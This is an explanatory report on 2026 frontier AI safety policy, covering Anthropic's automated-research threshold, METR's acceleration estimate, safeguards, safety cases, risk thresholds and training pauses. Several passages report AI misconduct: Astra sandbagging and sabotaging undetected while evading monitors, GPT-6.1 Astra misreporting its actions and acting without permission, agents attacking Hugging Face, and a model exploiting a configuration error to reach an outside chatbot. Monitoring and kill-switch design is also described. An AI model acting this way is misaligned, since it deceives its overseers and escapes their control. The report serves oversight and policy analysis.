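Anthropic made its first public judgement under the July wording in its August 2026 risk report, which assessed its models as of 15 July. The company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less firm, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible.

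METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

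A research programme that speeds up by a factor of 1.97 is about as dangerous as one that doubles its speed. A rule needs a threshold, but "less than a factor of 2" could have described anything from no acceleration to almost a doubling. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI, including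 data on three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results on one scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, including parts it could not publish, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Its team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

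METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez writes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025 but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also points to AI, since the change began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Researchers told METR that AI mainly helped people with their work and that fully independent contributions were only beginning to appear. The attribution to AI is plausible, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

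The estimates changed noticeably with the choice of models and method. The earliest estimate in the table comes from the blogger thezvi, who about six weeks before METR's study recalled the figure from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Estimate | Speed-up | What explains the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card (thezvi) | At least 1.5 | An early lower limit |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card (Infobae) | 1.7 | Leaves out the newest unreleased models |
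| METR, main estimate (Bot Mutiny) | 1.9 | Includes the unreleased models |
| METR, other ways of analysing the data (Bot Mutiny) | 1.1 to 2.9 | Varies the analysis choices |
| METR, all developers' models (Bot Mutiny) | 1.4 | Adds other companies' results |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher (Rodriguez) | 1.4 | Allows for a one-off jump at Mythos |

Ord objects that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If that jump accounts for part of the rise, the underlying rate of improvement has changed less than it appears. The later internal models weaken this explanation, since a one-off jump would not also make the models after it improve faster. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR's conclusion did not rest mainly on the test scores, which are just the part Anthropic left unredacted. He may be right,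 but readers cannot check whether the redacted evidence rebuts Ord's objection.

The 1.4 figure for all developers' models has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making the recent rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are. Rodriguez reported that the economist Karthik Tadepalli looked at public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

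The scores also cover only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can mark. Chan and Huamani explained in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not know whether Anthropic's models have improved as quickly at messier work. The index could also understate progress. Scores on mathematics tests have not risen much faster than before, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

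### Why 1.9 does not settle it

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the scores don't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Whether it must act therefore depends on the burden of proof. Anthropic must act if it has to take precautions until it can rule out a doubling. If its duties change only once someone proves a doubling, they have not changed yet, because the interval extends below 2. Anthropic's definition uses words such as "expect" and "plausible", but does not state how confident the company has to be.

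More data would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't remove every doubt. The interval measures how much the result might vary by chance if the method is sound. It doesn't cover the possibility that the index rewards the wrong skills, or that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which METR considered possible.

METR's comparison also differs from Anthropic's test. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, but Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest long stretch of progress made without significant help from AI. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. If that faster pace had continued for three generations of models without much help from AI, it would have become the baseline rate that progress had to double.

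On 6 November, Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's public findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This was a reasonable reading of METR's overall judgement of "around twice", but that judgement depends heavily on evidence she had not seen.

### The determination of 10 November

Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files for investors before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

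Anthropic's system card, or technical documentation, for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated a day before that last filing. In it, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. It also said the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff.

The two statements are compatible because the acceleration test measures the company's rate of progress rather than a property of any single model. Most capability thresholds concern whether a model can do something dangerous, which a developer can check by testing that model. The acceleration test requires a series of models, a baseline and a forecast, and a company may meet the threshold even if no particular model has crossed it. A law that applied only to models that had crossed a threshold could therefore miss a company in Anthropic's position.

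Relying on expectations can let a company begin its precautions sooner. A model's scores are available only after the research and training are finished, so a company that waits for them to show a faster trend may begin months late, when some of the faster work is already over. But an outsider can check a past score more easily than a forecast, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. The filing is still notable as an admission, though companies have legal reasons to disclose in a prospectus anything that might go wrong.

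On 5 November, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, promised a fuller report "in the coming weeks" on how fast the company is progressing and where it stands under the policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). In the filing, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and what meeting the threshold implied, although its policy already lists measures for that level.

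### Changing a definition as the threshold comes near

A company that writes its own thresholds can rewrite them when one of its models gets close to them, and the timing of Anthropic's changes gives some reason for suspicion. The company dropped its promise to define tests in advance in March 2025, replaced its levels as the basis for safeguards in February 2026, and changed the definition of automated research in April and July. The July wording took effect a week before the company assessed its models for the August report, in which it found the acceleration to be just below the threshold.

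The defence of changing the definitions is that the early ones were poor, and there is good evidence for this. The 2023 policy left ASL-4 undefined because nobody had built such a system. When METR reviewed the February 2026 risk report, it objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. A test based only on replacing staff would not cover that possibility either, and Mythos 5.2 would still be below the threshold today. The acceleration test does cover it, and is precise enough for outsiders to calculate a factor of 1.97 and challenge the company's description of it.

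The number of revisions matters less than whether they made the threshold harder to reach. The July wording makes it harder by requiring a doubling of the fastest earlier rate, but easier by counting expected progress and requiring only that AI plausibly explain a substantial part of that progress. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, shortly before a planned sale of shares, so it seems unlikely that the company had revised the definition to avoid ever crossing the threshold. The revisions may still have caused a delay. Anthropic could settle that question by publishing, with each change, whether its current models would have met the old definition.

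## Matching safeguards to the level and judging the risk that remains

Once a developer concludes that a model has reached a threshold, it has to choose safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is small enough. The right safeguards depend on how the harm would happen. A filter on the public website won't stop a thief who has copied the weights from misusing them, and a model could still misbehave on its developer's own computers even if its weights are well protected from theft.

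### Three families of safeguards

Limits on use make it harder for people to get dangerous help from a model. Security protects the weights from theft. Checks on the model's own behavior make it less likely to cause harm that nobody asked for, or catch its attempts to do so.

Anthropic's safeguards for known chemical and biological weapons, which it still calls ASL-3 protections, mostly limit how the model is used. Separate programs called classifiers screen the model's conversations for weapons content. Some scientists have good reasons to ask about dangerous organisms, so Anthropic exempts certain trusted users. It also has testers attack the classifiers, pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and gathers intelligence on what attackers are trying. For security, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over the outside programs and updates that staff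 install.

For new weapons, the company recommends similar measures, but strong enough that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or steal its weights. It expects this to need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security for model weights, based on the attackers each level should stop. SL4, the fourth level, should stop most routine operations by the states best at hacking.

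The table summarises what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

| Threshold | Limits on use | Security | Checks on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Refusals or fast detection of misuse, hard to jailbreak | Stops opportunistic thieves | None listed |
| New weapons | Holds against well-funded teams | Roughly SL4 | None listed |
| Untrustworthy AI in high-stakes work | None listed | None listed | Restricted access for the model, code review, monitoring, tests for sabotage |
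| Automated research | Holds against state-backed teams and the company's own staff | Roughly SL4 | The same checks, to a higher standard |

Anthropic would adjust the SL4 requirement to the strongest likely attacker outside a credible system of industry-wide rules. Developers inside the system would not have to guard against theft by one another. The security a model needs would therefore depend on politics as well as on what the model can do.

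Because of competition, Anthropic promises less for itself than it recommends for everyone. For new weapons, it commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more kinds of request, and to sharing ideas for detection and response with policymakers. For automated research, it plans ambitious research projects on security and complete logs of critical development work, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The difference has mattered since 10 November, when Anthropic said it had met the automated research threshold. Anthropic recommends security near SL4 at this level, but its own plan is to do research that might eventually provide such security.

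### Watching what a model does

While sabotage by a model is only just plausible, its developer can simply argue that the model is not capable of it. As models improve, this argument fails, and the developer needs evidence that the model is unlikely to attempt sabotage or that monitors would catch an attempt.

In the monitoring system OpenAI described in August 2026, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything worrying to slower, more expensive AI investigators. The investigators look through the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to staff, who should pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses.

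Monitoring may become less reliable as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to break security rules without being told to. Astra should therefore break fewer rules, but its monitors are more likely to miss the violations that do occur.

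OpenAI's leaders have since proposed making this problem part of the threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The criteria at the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. This focus is sensible because many other checks depend on monitoring, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

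### When the safeguards have to be ready

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for a model rated High and during development for one rated Critical. The safeguards for a High model depend on the danger. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires security for the weights, plus safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. For hacking, it adds safeguards against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement, it requires only security. ARI, a US policy group, mentions an allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for hacking, without some of the safeguards required for that rating.

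For Critical models, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not list those safeguards itself. OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level.

When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let other work continue. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release. By then they included isolated test environments, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring whenever Astra used tools,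 and a test of its conduct that it had to pass before staff could use it.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what "specified" means. Its August posts describe the controls for Astra in some detail, which could count as specifying them. But OpenAI published no general Critical standard that outsiders could compare with those controls, and it settled many of the requirements after the model already existed, which made it easier to choose requirements it could meet.

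The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was apparently still in force at the start of December 2026, as the promised revision did not seem to have appeared. When OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach. In November, OpenAI described new safety reviews between research, internal use and public release.

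Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It applies some safety and security measures during ordinary development, before a model reaches one of these levels, and then explicitly decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the September 2025 version of its framework, the company reviews a safety case before publicly launching a model that has reached a relevant level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also applies to large-scale internal use. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels for certain dangers.

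Both companies recognise that some models need safeguards before release. Google DeepMind relies more on judging each model, while OpenAI's written order to halt is clearer. The Astra case suggests that the difference may be smaller in practice, since OpenAI also had to judge which work was safe to continue.

### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Developers can also release a dangerous model to some people and withhold it from others. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found unknown flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old, and had turned some into working attacks. Anthropic withheld it from the public but gave access, through Project Glasswing, to dozens of organisations, including Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software.

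This approach relies less on filters. An engineer repairing a browser needs the same help as a criminal attacking it, so a filter that blocks the criminal also hinders the engineer. By choosing who could use the model, Anthropic could let defenders use its full ability. But smaller organisations outside the project had to wait for access, although they also have software to protect.

The restriction could only delay attackers' access to similar capabilities. ARI cites security experts who expected competitors and open-weight models to catch up fairly soon, but attackers could no longer use any flaws that the project's members had fixed by then. ARI praises Anthropic's restraint but points out that it was voluntary. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking, so one of the most cautious release decisions of 2026 seems to have come from the company's judgement rather than from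 a threshold in its published rules.

OpenAI took a different approach with Astra, releasing it widely on 3 September but restricting what most people could do with it. Ordinary users got a version that refused advanced hacking requests. A small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model also refused a broader range of requests from accounts OpenAI considered higher risk. By November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed a separate product for security work, GPT-6 Cyber.

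This let far more people benefit from the model, but it relied much more on the filters. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the model's own refusals. Classifiers and human investigators provide further protection, but OpenAI's announcement gave no comparable figure for them.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. This is hard to avoid if attacks are rare. Suppose one task in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor flags 99% of attacks and 1% of legitimate tasks. Out of a million tasks, it would flag 99 attacks and 9,999 legitimate tasks, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. OpenAI could make such a monitor less sensitive, but the monitor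 would then miss more attacks.

Restricting users was probably the safer choice while so many flaws were unrepaired, because it did not depend on filters holding against millions of people. Astra's wider release is easier to defend if the filters work about as well as OpenAI believes. Both companies still had to protect the weights, since anyone who stole them could remove the filters and ignore the list of approved users.

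OpenAI's next decision depended on the model's conduct. In late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in tests of how well it did what people wanted. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* account that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. A scheme based only on capability might have let OpenAI release it with the same safeguards as Astra.

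### From lists of controls to safety cases

The simplest way to match safeguards to a level is to list the ones that level requires, as Anthropic did in 2023. An inspector can easily check whether a company has encrypted its weights or installed a classifier. But a company can meet every requirement and still have a dangerous model, because the classifier may miss a new jailbreak or the list may omit a new danger.

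A safety case makes the developer responsible for explaining why its system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries with a risk of serious accidents have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, including use within the company.

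The argument starts with a claim about a particular use, for example that offering a model on a public website will not make a catastrophic attack by novices significantly more likely. The developer then divides this into smaller claims and provides evidence for each. OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests several that would fit:

- The model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks. The evidence might be attacks by skilled testers.
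- If someone does get dangerous help, monitors will stop them before they can do unacceptable harm. The evidence might be how long staff took to catch testers posing as attackers.
- The people who have access to a less restricted version will not misuse it. The evidence might be the results of background checks.

The developer would also need to show that thieves are unlikely to get the weights. To address the danger from the model itself, the developer could argue that the model cannot complete a harmful plan alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that it lacks the access it would need. OpenAI already asks its staff to set out the ways harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the remaining risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adds to this list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold.

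Laying out the argument shows how much the conclusion depends on each claim, which a list of controls does not. If the conclusion requires four independent claims to be true, and the developer is 95% confident in each, the developer should be only about 81% confident in the conclusion (0.95⁴). That confidence should be higher if any one of the claims would be enough on its own.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes extending this approach to training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge unpredictably, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

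The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and track how often a model recognises that it is being tested. They should also have the model attack its own isolated environment to find gaps they can close, and keep tamper-proof records of its actions. A live monitor should be able to pause a run before it causes harm. The automated programs that grade the model should not see its written reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions.

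Several of these measures respond directly to what the agents did in the Hugging Face attack, but the guidelines do not cover internal or public deployment. thezvi doubted the guidelines would be enough, though he thought fully implementing them would be an enormous improvement.

A safety case is more flexible than a list of compulsory controls. A developer can replace a weak safeguard with a better one without rewriting its policy, and can explain how several imperfect measures work together. ARI also values safety cases because they require developers to state their assumptions and remaining uncertainties. But the same flexibility makes a developer's promise harder to enforce. An outsider can see that a required classifier is missing, but can challenge a safety case only by finding a flaw in its reasoning or evidence, some of which the company may have redacted. The developer also chooses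 what evidence to present and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Requiring a short list of controls alongside the safety case would give outsiders at least something simple to check.

### How much risk may remain

In the earlier example of ten would-be attackers, a model raised the expected number of catastrophes from 0.01 to 0.1 a year, an increase of 0.09. If safeguards remove 95% of that increase, the model adds 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.0045 catastrophes a year. The table shows how the result changes as the 95% figure varies.

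| Share of added risk removed | Catastrophes added per year | Total per year | Average time between catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| 80% | 0.018 | 0.028 | 36 years |
| 95% | 0.0045 | 0.0145 | 69 years |
| 99% | 0.0009 | 0.0109 | 92 years |

Nobody can measure this share directly. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate is the share of hacking-related test requests it refused, not the share of risk removed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.915²⁰) of succeeding at least once. However, one answered request is rarely enough for a whole attack, and OpenAI may ban the attacker long before the twentieth attempt. The reduction in risk could therefore be well above or below 91.5%.

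Extra safeguards help only if they fail for different reasons. Two filters that each stop 80% of attackers will together stop 96% if their failures are unrelated. If the same jailbreak always defeats both, they will stop only 80%, and five times as many attackers will get through. A developer therefore has to test its safeguards together.

Even with an accurate estimate of the remaining risk, the developer needs a risk threshold, which defines how much risk is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they deal directly with harm, but are harder to assess reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators would ultimately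 have the most legitimacy to set the acceptable level of risk.

Other industries' limits suggest how demanding a risk threshold could be. In the survey cited by Anderson-Samways and colleagues, the most lenient limit for accidents that kill at least a thousand people was one in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. The model in the example would add 45 times that amount even with safeguards that are 95% effective. To meet the limit, its safeguards would have to remove about 99.9% of the added risk. To be 95% confident that they do, testers would need roughly 2,700 independent attempts without a safeguard failure, even if every attempt were as realistic as a real attack. The attackers in the example are invented, but a real developer with a similarly strict limit would face the same difficulty.

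Companies have mostly avoided setting a numerical limit on the risk they will accept. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as strengthening the requirements behind that phrase. But ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI mostly failed to state how confident it had to be that the safeguards worked, so the framework was not much of a commitment. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it considers the scale and probability of harm and allows "appropriate safety margins", but its account of how it accepts risk gives no numerical limit.

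A single number for the remaining risk could suggest false precision, and it would leave out the benefits. Anthropic's risk reports discuss whether a model's benefits justify its risks. That comparison could reasonably favour releasing a model that helps thousands of engineers repair their software. But people who never use the model bear some of the risk, while the company receives much of the income.

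A developer that cannot defend one figure could publish a range, along with the assumptions that affect it most. In the example, a developer that believed its safeguards removed between 80% and 99% of the added risk would report between 0.0009 and 0.018 extra catastrophes a year. Anyone deciding whether to release the model would need to know that the upper figure is 20 times the lower one.

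## What a developer can be trusted to decide alone

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive usually decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. Colleagues advise, and the board can intervene. Each company makes these decisions under voluntary policies that it wrote and can change.

### Who signs off on a model

At OpenAI, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may accept whatever risk remains. A board committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

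The advisory group has little independence. OpenAI's leaders appoint its chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group, so it cannot stall them. Letting the leaders decide alone makes sense in an emergency, when the company may have to withdraw a model within an hour, but it also lets them release a model without waiting for advice. ailabwatch expected the leaders to do whatever they wanted, and doubted that the advisory group or the board would object, or would succeed if they did.

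The group also depends on the staff who supply its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

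The board and the Trust must both approve the report themselves when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already pose. Anthropic must then also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits continuing would bring, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

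This requirement depends on the argument the executives use rather than on how dangerous the model is. If they conclude, even wrongly, that a very capable model is safe enough in absolute terms, they can proceed on their own authority.

The board and the Trust may also hear about ordinary decisions later than they used to. Under the May 2025 version of the policy, the two executives had to share a decision to proceed before acting on it, whereas now they have to share it promptly after approving a risk report. Between reports, Anthropic can start using a new model internally and explain the decision afterwards. If it finds the model significantly riskier than those it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

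The Trust has gained some powers in return. Since April 2026 it has been able to require an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. But changes to the policy need only the board's approval, so the board could remove the Trust's vote on marginal risk after merely consulting the Trust.

Employees provide another check. Anthropic must show the unredacted report to at least 200 of its employees, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation.

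### Why Anthropic stopped promising to hold back

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, Anthropic would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking the model's answers on a dangerous subject. If those were not enough, it would replace the public model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

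This promise had an exception in a footnote. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection, and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act.

The February rewrite made the reasoning in that footnote central to the policy. Anthropic described catastrophic risk as a collective action problem, in which each developer has reason to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off. If one developer pauses while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It said of the industry-wide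 recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's plans now include a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security and other safeguards. The company calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress towards them. It says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to reach it.

Anthropic acknowledged when it made the change that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The best defence of the timing is that a company should admit it may not keep a promise before anyone has to rely on that promise. Even Karnofsky, who had urged companies to make such promises, doubted that the promises would last. But the change gives other developers less reason to hold back, because they can no longer count on Anthropic to do so.

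The effect became clearer in November, when Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research. The closest threshold in the 2025 policy was the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. A model that reached it needed at least security against theft by states. Under that policy, Anthropic would have had to provide that security, hold back or use the exception in the footnote. The new policy calls only for research towards that security.

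### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, but those circumstances depend on its competitors. In the table, "highly capable" means that a model crosses the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
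| Competitors have highly capable models, or soon will | Strong evidence that all of them can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as much as they do, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard | Strong evidence of this, and that Anthropic could adopt it at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out many likely situations. For example, if Anthropic has two close rivals, one careful and one secretive, it has no duty to delay, because it has no clear lead and cannot show that both rivals are careful. Yet a race could be very dangerous in that situation. Since April, the policy has allowed for pauses in other cases, and Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" them, but the executives would decide.

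The November announcement suggests that the first promise could matter in practice. Anthropic based its finding partly on models it expects to build, so it may soon have a highly capable one. It would then have to delay only if it had clear evidence that rivals such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind were not close behind. That evidence could be hard to get, because companies reveal little about their unreleased models.

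OpenAI's 2025 framework starts from the opposite position. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It may then require less of itself, but only under these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
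- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It remains more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

If OpenAI cannot find out what a rival has done, its safeguards stay in place, whereas Anthropic would be free to continue in the same situation. Both companies will probably lack this information much of the time. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. OpenAI's rule is better designed for this uncertainty, although its standard for adequate safeguards is so vague that the company may rarely need the exception.

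ailabwatch, otherwise a harsh critic of the framework, welcomed the clause. It thought a public admission was better than the alternative, and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. But it did not trust OpenAI to remain more protective than its rival.

Even if OpenAI did, the risk could rise a lot. In the earlier example with ten would-be attackers, safeguards that removed 95% of the added risk left 0.0045 extra catastrophes a year. If a rival's safeguards removed only 80%, OpenAI could weaken its own until they removed 81% and still be more protective than the rival. Its model would then add 0.0171 catastrophes a year, almost four times as many. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI's leaders would decide whether the company had met it.

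### Five developers with a small risk each

Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If one developer stopped, it would fall only to about 3.9%. Managers at each of the five might reasonably say that the world would be almost as dangerous without them, but if all five carry on for this reason, the risk stays at 4.9%.

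A developer also adds almost as much risk when it has rivals as when it has none: 0.96 percentage points with four others, compared with 1 point alone. If society were willing to accept a total risk of 1%, each of the five would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.2%.

Marginal-risk reasoning is much more convincing when one model can replace another. If a criminal wants help with a known weapon, and four unguarded models would give it, withdrawing a fifth achieves almost nothing. Each of the five developers can truthfully say this, although together they could remove the danger. Anthropic is right that a developer acting alone cannot solve that problem.

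Marginal-risk reasoning does not work for harm that starts inside one company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running, and the existence of other companies' models did not make the attack less harmful. A model that sabotages its successor would also add to the total risk, whatever rivals were doing. Neither company's policy limits this reasoning to misuse, where it makes most sense.

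The reasoning can also weaken safeguards across the industry. When one developer lowers its safeguards, it raises the background risk against which the next developer compares its own, so the next reduction seems to add less risk. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. The public would then at least know how large the total risk had become.

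### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI paused training of its leading models twice in three months. After the July attack on Hugging Face, it imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, a model in training used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

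Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could improve security, as reported in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and it included that decision in its November account of how it manages risk.

The company has since introduced Control Room, a system for stopping its models quickly. The Insider explains that the software running a model needs Control Room's permission before it produces an answer. If staff or an automated monitor withdraw permission, the model stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the most advanced research models stop until it is working again. This makes future pauses easier to carry out, but people still have to decide when to start and end them.

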